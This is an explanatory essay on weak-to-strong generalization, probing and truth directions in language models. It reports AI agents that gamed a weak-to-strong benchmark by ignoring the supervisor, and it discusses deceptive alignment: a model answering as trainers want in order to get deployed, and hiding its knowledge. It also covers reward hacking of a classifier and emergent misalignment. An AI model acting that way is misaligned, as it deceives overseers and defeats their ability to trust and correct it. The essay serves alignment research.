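# What weak-to-strong generalization assumes about a strong model's latent concept of the intended task

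## Training a model that knows more than its supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on the answers of a less capable one and becomes better at the task than the model it learned from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect and introduced its standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned that people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody could test this situation directly in 2023, so they used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the more capable system. The less capable party is called the weak supervisor, the more capable one is the strong student, and the supervisor's answers, right or wrong, are the weak labels. Whether the effect will carry over to people supervising machines depends a good deal on what the student has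 learned about the task before it trains on those labels.

### Pretraining, finetuning and human feedback

A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple units joined by connections, whose strengths (the "weights") change during training. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it gradually learns abstract features of this data that let it interpret new inputs.

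The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had the fact, but only Tülu 3 gave it in a usable form.

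Finetuning is further training in which a developer adjusts a pretrained model's weights on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised finetuning, the dataset pairs inputs with the outputs the developer wants, and the model learns to reproduce those outputs.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits tasks where people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can define one. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score, to predict those choices. In the common version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for answer 1 gives about 73%. Finally, developers use reinforcement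 learning to train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is a proxy, as Lambert stresses, and its quality depends on the comparisons it was trained on. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer so that no person has to judge it.

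### When people cannot check the work

Human feedback works as long as the people giving it can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A reviewer could not reliably say whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Automatic tests help check whether the code follows the user's intentions, but they help much less with honesty and safety. If a reward model were trained on the reviewer's judgments, its training data would include the reviewer's mistakes, and nobody could predict how it would score the cases the reviewer didn't understand.

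The mistakes are also unlikely to be random. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues this about AI agents that do research. Training favors work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Activations and linear probes

If people cannot judge a model's output, they might look inside the model instead. As a network processes a text, each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. One can think of this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If a layer separates true statements from false ones, their activations should fall in different parts of that space.

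A linear probe tests for this. A researcher runs the model on inputs with known labels, records the activations h at one layer, and fits a classifier to them, often p = σ(v·h + b), where p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training changes only the weights v and the bias b, not the model's own weights. It fits a flat boundary meant to separate activations where the concept is present from those where it is absent. The vector v is perpendicular to that boundary, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes it as aligned with the concept's direction. The researcher then checks the probe on inputs that were not used to train it.

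The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels got the category wrong 99% of the time. At the last block probed, the error was 31%. The deeper layers put the information into a form that a very simple classifier can use, though they can't hold more information about the picture than the pixels do.

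Probes are therefore a natural tool for finding a latent concept, meaning a distinction that a model represents internally whether or not its outputs show it. But it is easy to read too much into their results. Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit-recognition network before training, and the random weights alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score shows that a simple classifier can recover the information from the activations, but not that the network learned the concept or uses it to produce its answers.

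### The 2023 experiment

One dataset Burns and colleagues used was SciQ, a collection of simple science questions. They turned it into a yes-or-no task in which the model judges whether a candidate answer to a question is correct. Right and wrong answers were equally common, so guessing would score 50%.

They split the examples in half. They finetuned a small pretrained model on the first half with the true labels, and this model became the weak supervisor. They ran it on the second half and recorded its predictions as probabilities, which preserved how confident each prediction was. Then they finetuned a large pretrained model on the second half, using the supervisor's predictions instead of the true labels. For comparison, they also finetuned a copy of the large model on true labels. They called this copy's score the strong ceiling and used it to estimate how well the large model could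 do the task with its full abilities.

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, with pretraining compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. "GPT-2-level" refers to a small relative of GPT-4, not to the GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers repeated the procedure on 22 language datasets, which covered ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other topics. They also tried chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, and the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where it had to predict which of two responses a person preferred. In that third setting they measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not use it to train an assistant.

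Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

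PGR measures how much of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's ceiling is recovered, so it can mislead when students have different gaps. In a side experiment on photographs, AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised two stronger networks. One reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, so it was more accurate but had a lower PGR, about 42%. Calculating PGR also requires true labels for the test questions, so nobody can do it for a task beyond human judgment.

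### What it found

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. Burns and colleagues report that on the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level supervisor. They report a lower median, about 25%, for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Adding a training term that rewards the student's confidence in its own predictions raised that median to nearly 80%.

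On chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% where supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning.

In reward modeling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This setting is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants, so its results matter more than those from the language benchmarks. The researchers concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

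Those results are from 2023 and used that year's models. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported on a version of the problem with two small open models and a dataset of chat preferences. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents working in parallel then reached 0.97 in five days. Some agents scored well without using the weak supervisor, for instance by always picking the most common answer to a math problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

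The gains did not carry over to a large model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the same study, tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 and got half a point of improvement, which is within the noise. The method corrects the weak labels using the strong model's own preference between two answers, but that preference was too slight to help much. The researchers suspect that they asked the model too crudely. Whether or not they are right, a method that relies on the student's own view of the task can do little when it cannot elicit that view.

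### Why copying should not work

It is odd that the method works, because training penalizes the student for every departure from the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. A student that matched the supervisor's answers on every question would have a PGR of 0. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says one might expect the student to pick up all of its supervisor's errors. Why does the student in the worked example score 72% rather than 60%?

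Burns and colleagues propose that pretraining has already given the strong student a good representation of the task, so the weak labels only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows".

Lambert describes a similar view of finetuning in general, in which most of a model's potential is already in the base model and later training draws it out. He cites an open model, OLMoE, whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the training after pretraining. But he thinks the view holds mainly for light finetuning, and less for frontier models, which now go through a great deal of reinforcement learning. The 2023 experiments used fairly light finetuning, with two passes through each language dataset, so the weak labels plausibly taught the student little. For the same reason, they provide less evidence about abilities a model acquires after pretraining.

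Latent knowledge is not the only possible explanation for a student outperforming its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies linear regression with a student that has the same capacity as its teacher and learns by the same rule. In its analysis, the student's performance depends mainly on how many teacher-labeled examples it gets, and an intermediate number works better than a very large one. Such a student has no pretrained concepts to draw on. If it can still outperform its teacher, then outperforming a teacher is not enough to show that a student already had the concept.

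### What the method was for

To align a superintelligence, Burns and colleagues adopted an indirect plan from Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's superalignment work. Developers would first align a model just capable enough to do alignment research, check it with the best tests available, and then have it work out how to align far more capable systems. Weak-to-strong training was one candidate for the first step, since even that first model would probably exceed human ability in important ways.

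Part of this plan has since happened. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised training methods against failures such as deception and sycophancy, and their best methods outperformed one-shot ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But that work was scored on fixed benchmarks, and the plan needs weak supervision for the research that no benchmark can score, where human labels are least reliable.

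For that research, the student's own concepts would have to make up for what the labels lack. Burns and colleagues list, as one assumption of their plan, that a superhuman base model will have some concept, such as honesty, that is natural enough to the model for people to elicit. They also assume that this concept extends to new cases in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands.

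## The five claims inside the assumption

Burns and colleagues call the concept they hope to elicit "alignment-complete", apparently meaning that eliciting it would be enough for the rest of their plan to work. Their assumption about it combines three claims: that the model has the concept, that people can elicit it, and that it extends to new cases in ways people would endorse. They list a separate assumption that elicited concepts are robust enough to optimize against, or that nobody will need to optimize against them much. When discussing how their experiments differ from the real problem, they add a fifth claim, that the student has to learn the task, when it could instead learn to predict its supervisor.

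As a list of premises, the argument is:

1. The strong model represents the intended task.
2. That representation is salient, so training reaches it easily.
3. The weak labels select it, rather than a rival concept that fits them as well or better.
4. It extends to new cases in a way people would endorse.
5. It holds up when developers train another model to score well by its judgment.

Burns and colleagues say they do not think their assumptions are "necessarily valid" by default. They want researchers to test them, work toward making them true, or prepare for their failure. Their four other assumptions are that base models have no long-term goals, that AI capabilities grow gradually enough to leave time for the work, that moderately superhuman models are sufficient to solve alignment, and that developers can put off the hard philosophical questions about human values. The last three concern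 the plan around the method, but the one about goals directly affects what the weak labels can achieve.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) sound more confident in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They write that pretrained models already have rich representations of mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, so developers should not have to teach models much about these concepts and can simply elicit them. In their method, the model labels a dataset without a supervisor, and a search algorithm looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. On math solutions and on questions about common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on the true ones. This is good evidence for the first two premises on those tasks, since the model had no outside labels to learn from.

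### Four candidate concepts

Burns and colleagues name four things they might elicit, each in the form of a question:

- **Safety:** does an AI system's behavior put human lives or well-being at risk in important ways?
- **Honesty:** is a given statement true or false?
- **Instruction following:** does a behavior faithfully follow the user's instruction?
- **Code security:** does a program have important vulnerabilities or backdoors, and is it safe to run?

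Ideally, they say, developers would elicit several related concepts and check that the answers agree.

Some of these entries require more of the model than others. Whether a program has a backdoor is mostly a fact about the program, but whether a behavior threatens well-being "in important ways" depends on what people consider important. A model could predict every consequence of the behavior and still classify it differently than people would. The entry on honesty is about truth, whereas elsewhere in the paper honesty means reporting what one believes, which a model could do and still be wrong.

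### How each claim can fail

The first premise requires the model to have an answer for each case, not only a general grasp of the task. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to school math problems with political opinions. A good method should score correct solutions high, wrong ones low and opinions somewhere in between. The methods they tested, which used either no labels or labels for easier questions only, gave scores that were about as confident for the opinions as for the math. The study did not include weak-to-strong finetuning, but the danger is similar. If the model has no answer to elicit, training can still produce one, and it may look just like the elicited ones.

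A model can also have a concept that training fails to elicit. A large language model can certainly tell whether a poem contains the word "sun". Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and their method did no better than chance. A few correct labels would probably have revealed the rule, so low salience matters most when labels are scarce or unreliable.

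Fine-tuning can fail to elicit even a salient concept if another concept fits the labels better. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the extra term that rewards confidence, it fell from around 0.8 to about 0.05. The pretrained models contained the same knowledge as before, but repeating the verdict fitted every label, whereas answering correctly fitted only the labels the supervisor had got right.

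Suppose the labels do select the model's concept of safety, and that this concept covers injury, death and financial loss. The model's judgments match people's on faulty brakes and dangerous drugs. But it would also classify as safe a technology that causes none of these harms and leaves people unable to run their own affairs, and most people who understood that technology would disagree. The model would make this error even though the labels selected the closest concept it had, because that concept doesn't quite match what people meant by safety.

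The last premise can fail even for a concept that is right almost everywhere. A classifier that catches 9,990 of every 10,000 insecure programs would be an excellent check on code from programmers who don't know it exists. But if a developer uses it as the reward for training a coding agent, the agent tries many programs, and training reinforces whatever scores well. If the insecure programs the classifier misses are easier to write than secure ones, the agent will drift toward them.

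How much this matters depends on what developers do with the concept. In the ideal case Burns and colleagues describe, developers could turn the elicited concept into a reward model and optimize it safely. At the other extreme, people would question it by hand as an "oracle", which puts far less optimization pressure on it. Wen and colleagues tried the more demanding use, training a reward model on labels from their method and using it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. However, the scores came from another reward model, so they would not have revealed a weakness that both reward models shared.

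The argument requires all five premises to be true. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 59%. A high PGR supports the first three as a group, for the kind of question tested. It supports the fourth much less, because researchers can calculate PGR only where they already have the right answers. It provides almost no support for the fifth until somebody trains a model against the student's judgments.

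### What it takes to have a concept

The word "represents" in the first premise can mean at least three things. The weakest meaning is that the model behaves as if it had the concept. A stronger one is that a simple decoder can extract information about the concept from the model's activations. The strongest is that the model uses that information to produce its output.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the weakest reading. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requiring a probability and others a decision. A model that estimates a patient's chance of disease at 40% should order the test if told to act above 33%. It should also order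 the test if told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, because that implies the same threshold.

If the model has something like a belief, one number z between 0 and 1 should account for all its answers to a case. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder used

logit(P(yes)) = a + b·logit(z),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The slope b sets how sharply the decisions change with the belief, and a and b together fix the belief at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. They estimated z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Weaker models did much less well. Using two hidden numbers in place of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

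Capable models behave as if they had beliefs, at least in these settings, but behavior alone doesn't show whether a belief is the model's own or belongs to a character it is playing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The finetuned model answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time. They then used a truth probe on false claims that people of the period believed, such as the claim that an aether transmits light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, finetuning raised the score of these claims by only 0.05. The behavior was also shallow, since the model stood by such claims only 14% of the time when challenged. The researchers caution that their probes may track something close to belief, such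 as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

Having readable information is a different standard, and a model can meet it without any sign of it in its behavior. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation, and distinguish carrying information from carrying it in a usable form. Signals from the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further before a linear decoder can read the object's identity. A linear probe therefore tests whether information is usable, not whether the system uses it.

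Information alone also gives us no basis for calling a representation mistaken. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds identically to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. We could say that it represents "face or outlet" and never makes an error. It is wrong about outlets only if its job is to find faces. Likewise, correlations with the input can't determine whether an activation pattern that responds to both true statements and popular falsehoods is a flawed representation of truth or an accurate representation of what people say.

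Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information in the pattern to perform its task, a criterion quoted in *Representation in large language models* (2025). Researchers can check this by changing the pattern. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the example of a model that predicts "are" after the word "People". Editing its representation of "People" from plural to singular should change the prediction to "is". Harding also requires that a pattern be able to misrepresent its subject. *Representation in large language models* rejects that requirement, and Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for truth, since anything that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly.

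The first premise seems to need only the middle standard. Finetuning changes the model's weights, so it could connect usable information to the output even if the model had never used that information. The fourth premise benefits more from the strongest standard. If a model relied on a concept throughout pretraining, errors in the concept would often have made its predictions worse, so training would have tended to correct those errors, unlike errors in information the model never used.

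### Testing the criteria on popular opinion

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like. Accuracy means that it is mostly right on questions whose answers one would expect the model to have learned. Coherence means that it is logically consistent and does not change when a sentence is rephrased. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use means that the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

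A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect what most people in Western countries believe, a possibility Herrmann and Levinstein raise. Such a probe would still score well on accuracy, because researchers can only test it on settled questions, where popular belief is usually right. They can't test it on the claims they would most like to know about, such as whether string theory is correct.

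They think majority opinion also passes the test of coherence. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* supports them by proving that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency test of one leading method for finding knowledge without labels. Strictly speaking, majority opinion can be incoherent. Suppose one person accepts both A and B, another accepts only A, and a third accepts only B. Most accept A and most accept B, but most reject "A and B". A thorough test might catch this inconsistency, but it would not rule out a slightly different rival, namely what a single well-informed and consistent person would say.

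That rival also does well on uniformity, since a well-informed person has views on most subjects. It does well on use too, because predicting human writing constantly requires information about what people would say. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper rather than an umbrella for a walk in the rain, that is evidence that it uses the representation. But it might make the same recommendation whether the edit had changed its representation of what is true or of what people think.

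A representation of informed human opinion could thus meet all four criteria fairly well, and human labels might select it instead of a representation of truth. To tell the two apart, researchers would need tasks where the model can succeed only by departing from human opinion, such as predicting the result of an experiment that surprised experts. Performance on these tasks should drop if researchers damage the model's representation of truth, but not if they damage its representation of opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that tests of use are still limited, because nobody understands the overall procedure a language model uses to produce its output.

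A model can also meet the criteria on one question and fail them on the next. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents about a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Models trained on more plausible falsehoods usually still treated them as true under this sort of scrutiny. Whether the model seemed to believe the inverse cube law therefore depended on the request. In weak-to-strong training, a student could likewise have both the supervisor's version of a concept and a better one, and the wording of the task could affect which it uses.

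### Knowing what people want and acting on it

A model could have a concept of what people want that meets all these standards and still not do what they want. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive would both do better with more true beliefs, but would behave very differently. A fraudster, for example, needs an accurate idea of what his victims want. Similarly, a base model needs a concept of honesty to convincingly continue a swindler's sales pitch or a careful witness's testimony.

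The argument therefore depends on training to connect the concept to the output. Finetuning on weak labels does this for one narrow kind of output, by making the model's yes or no depend on whether, say, a program is secure. This is partly why Burns and colleagues prefer finetuning to putting labeled examples in a prompt. They think a prompt tends to make a model predict some useful kind of human text, while finetuning tends to make it output its latent knowledge, however it acquired it.

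This produces a classifier. To get an assistant that writes secure code, developers still have to use the classifier as a reward, and the assistant could learn to satisfy the classifier without relying on a concept of security.

Training can also change the concept it is supposed to connect. Sturgeon and colleagues compared their historical characters with models that show emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on narrow bad examples makes a model's behavior broadly harmful. In the Llama version, false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from false toward true, compared with 0.05 for the historical characters' claims. When challenged, the misaligned models defended false statements 56% of the time. This is an extreme comparison because weak labels are not usually malicious, but the finetuned student's concept may still differ somewhat from the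 base model's.

All of this assumes that the model has no reason of its own to give the answers its trainers want. Burns and colleagues assume that base models will be highly intelligent but not highly agentic, with no long-term goals. Such a model would not be deceptively aligned, meaning it would not behave well during training in order to pursue other goals later. A model that did have goals, and understood that it was being trained, might answer correctly because correct answers would get it deployed. Training on the labels would reinforce those answers just as much as answers that came from a concept of honesty. Even if the model understood honesty perfectly, training could still strengthen the habit of saying whatever gets it through training. The model could also hide what it knows. Canavan and colleagues say that their tests do not cover models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

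A base model without goals can still write as a character who has them. Sturgeon and colleagues discuss the view that pretraining on the work of many writers leads a model to search for the persona that best fits its context. If so, weak labels full of a tired reviewer's mistakes might teach the student to answer as a tired reviewer. The assumption about goals also covers only base models, so developers who start with a model that has had extensive reinforcement learning would need separate evidence that it has no goals of its own.

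## Evidence that language models represent truth

Truth is the best-studied test of the first premise, that a strong model already represents the intended task. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that a system can track truth as a means to some other goal. They are responding to Shanahan's argument that a bare language model only captures which words tend to follow which, so nothing inside it can be sensitive to whether those words are true. In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but still left them able to track the truth in at least some areas. A model that has to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook should also benefit from getting the chemistry right. Whether language models do represent truth is an empirical question, which researchers have mostly studied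 by examining activations.

### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on human labels may learn human mistakes along with the truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using no labels. (Collin Burns was also the first author of the weak-to-strong paper a year later.) Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. It works in four steps:

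1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". One version of "Are cats mammals?" is now true and the other false.
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two versions would be their last word.
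4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, so that the two numbers for a question, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to 1 and are far apart.

The loss for one question is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, so on its own it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything. The second term penalizes this. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and the answer is yes if the average is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a probe that reversed every answer would do about equally well. In their evaluation, the researchers used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which required a little information from the labels.

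Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, without examples, gave 67.2% after correction for their tendency to favor one answer. A probe trained on the true labels reached 83.7%. CCS improves only slightly on direct questions, but it does so without using the models' answers.

In a second test, which bears more directly on latent knowledge, Burns, Ye and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would continue the pattern. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations apparently still separated right answers from wrong ones when the model's output did so less well. However, the wrong answers did not affect most of the models, and a series of correctly answered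 questions had a similar effect. The extra text may just have confused UnifiedQA, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about models that state something false while representing the truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann then tried CCS on LLaMA 30B, using plain statements paired with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes achieved a low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. The lowest possible score is 50%, because a probe's output can be read either way and the more accurate reading is used. At two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one.

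Those figures come from probes with a hidden layer of 100 units. It should be much harder to separate two groups with a purely linear probe once step 3 has given them the same average, though Levinstein and Herrmann say their other versions gave similar results. Their broader objection does not depend on the type of probe. Arbitrary features can satisfy CCS's consistency test, so a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found truth. Canavan and colleagues cite a demonstration by Farquhar and others that CCS can instead detect whether a character in the prompt agrees with the statement.

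### A direction for truth

A probe trained with labels has a better chance of finding truth, but it may not work on statements unlike those it was trained on. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested this kind of generalization on three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. It used sets of simple, uncontroversial statements, with a fixed template for each set: "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", and comparisons between two numbers. Other sets added "not" to these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

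In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on statements comparing numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. The two sets have almost nothing in common except that both mix true and false statements, so topic and wording can't easily explain the result. A truth direction is a single direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones on many subjects.

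The direction separating true from false statements was more general in larger models. In the smallest LLaMA-2, statements about numbers clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the largest model, both kinds separated along a common direction. Weak-to-strong generalization relies on stronger students having better concepts, and this trend supports that assumption, though it comes from only three models.

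### Changing the direction

A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use what the probe finds. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them, as one could see from the stocks he buys. Similarly, a probe might derive accurate answers from activations that the model uses for something else.

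Interventions test for this, as in the earlier example of editing "People" from plural to singular. If a direction represents whether the model itself classifies a statement as true, moving the activation along that direction should change what the model does next.

To find where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark gave the model a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same statement about Toronto, which is true. Replacements at the end of the statement, where the model could have stored a summary of the whole sentence, were among those that pushed it toward answering "TRUE".

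They then added a truth direction to the activations there. Their simplest method for finding the direction was to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones. They scaled it so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, from the probe's point of view. The model saw two labeled examples and then a new statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:". For each case they measured d, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", and calculated

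effect = (d_changed − d_false) / (d_true − d_false)

Here d_false and d_true are the averages for ordinary false and true statements, and d_changed is the average for false statements after the intervention. An effect of 0 means that the intervention did not change the average for false statements. An effect of 1 means that the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labeled true ones.

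In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 when added to false statements about Spanish vocabulary, and 0.97 in the other direction when subtracted from true ones. This transfer from geography to vocabulary is good evidence that the model uses something general. Logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe, found directions that classified the Spanish statements about as accurately but had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, so accuracy alone does not show which direction the model relies on.

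The experiment measured only which label the model gave. It did not test whether a model that now labels a false translation "TRUE" would also use that translation in a conversation.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) changed longer answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. On LLaMA 7B, probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. The researchers chose the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. They then shifted those activations in the truthful direction at every word the model wrote.

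The intervention raised the main score of Alpaca, a finetuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, since a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". For LLaMA itself, shifting activations along random directions barely changed the score, so the choice of direction matters. Giving LLaMA worked examples in the prompt raised its score to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention. On multiple-choice questions, the intervention improved Alpaca's accuracy by only about four points. Much of the knowledge was evidently already in the models, though prompting could elicit it as well as changing activations.

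### Why negation broke earlier probes

Truth probes have failed at the simple task of judging negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were trained on labeled statements about cities, animals, companies and other subjects. The last-layer probe was right 83% of the time on statements about science, a subject left out of its training data, but only 41% of the time on negated versions of those statements, which is worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to 53%.

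*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposes an explanation in which a model has two relevant directions. One separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other also separates them, but true and false swap sides when the sentences are negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes and tests this explanation.

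Suppose t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe that picks up both directions gives a score of

g·t + k·t·s

where g and k are the weights on the general direction and the reversing one. For ordinary sentences this equals (g + k)·t, so the probe works however the weight is divided. For negated sentences it equals (g − k)·t. If k is larger than g, the probe gets negated statements backwards. Training data without negations can't reveal the problem.

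Marks and Tegmark suggest that the reversing direction may represent something like association, or how closely two things go together. Beijing and China are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China," which is true, and "Beijing is not in China," which is false.

Poulis and colleagues tracked the two directions through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on ordinary statements about cities was nearly perfect on those statements and scored about 0 on their negations. In the middle layers, it began to work on both. The general direction was weak at layer 7, equal to the reversing one at layer 12 and dominant after that.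 This pattern is consistent with the model representing the association first and processing "not" later.

This makes the failure look less serious, since a researcher can choose a later layer. But it doesn't explain the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they probed the last few layers of an older model and used probes more flexible than linear ones.

### Statements that take work to judge

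People most need help supervising tasks that require working something out, which is harder than retrieving a fact. Poulis and colleagues tested claims about how many of five listed cities are in a given country, such as Germany. The model had the facts, and the hard part was counting. A probe trained on similar statements about two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter lists. Similarly, probes that did well on arithmetic with one operation did much worse with two, and worse still with three.

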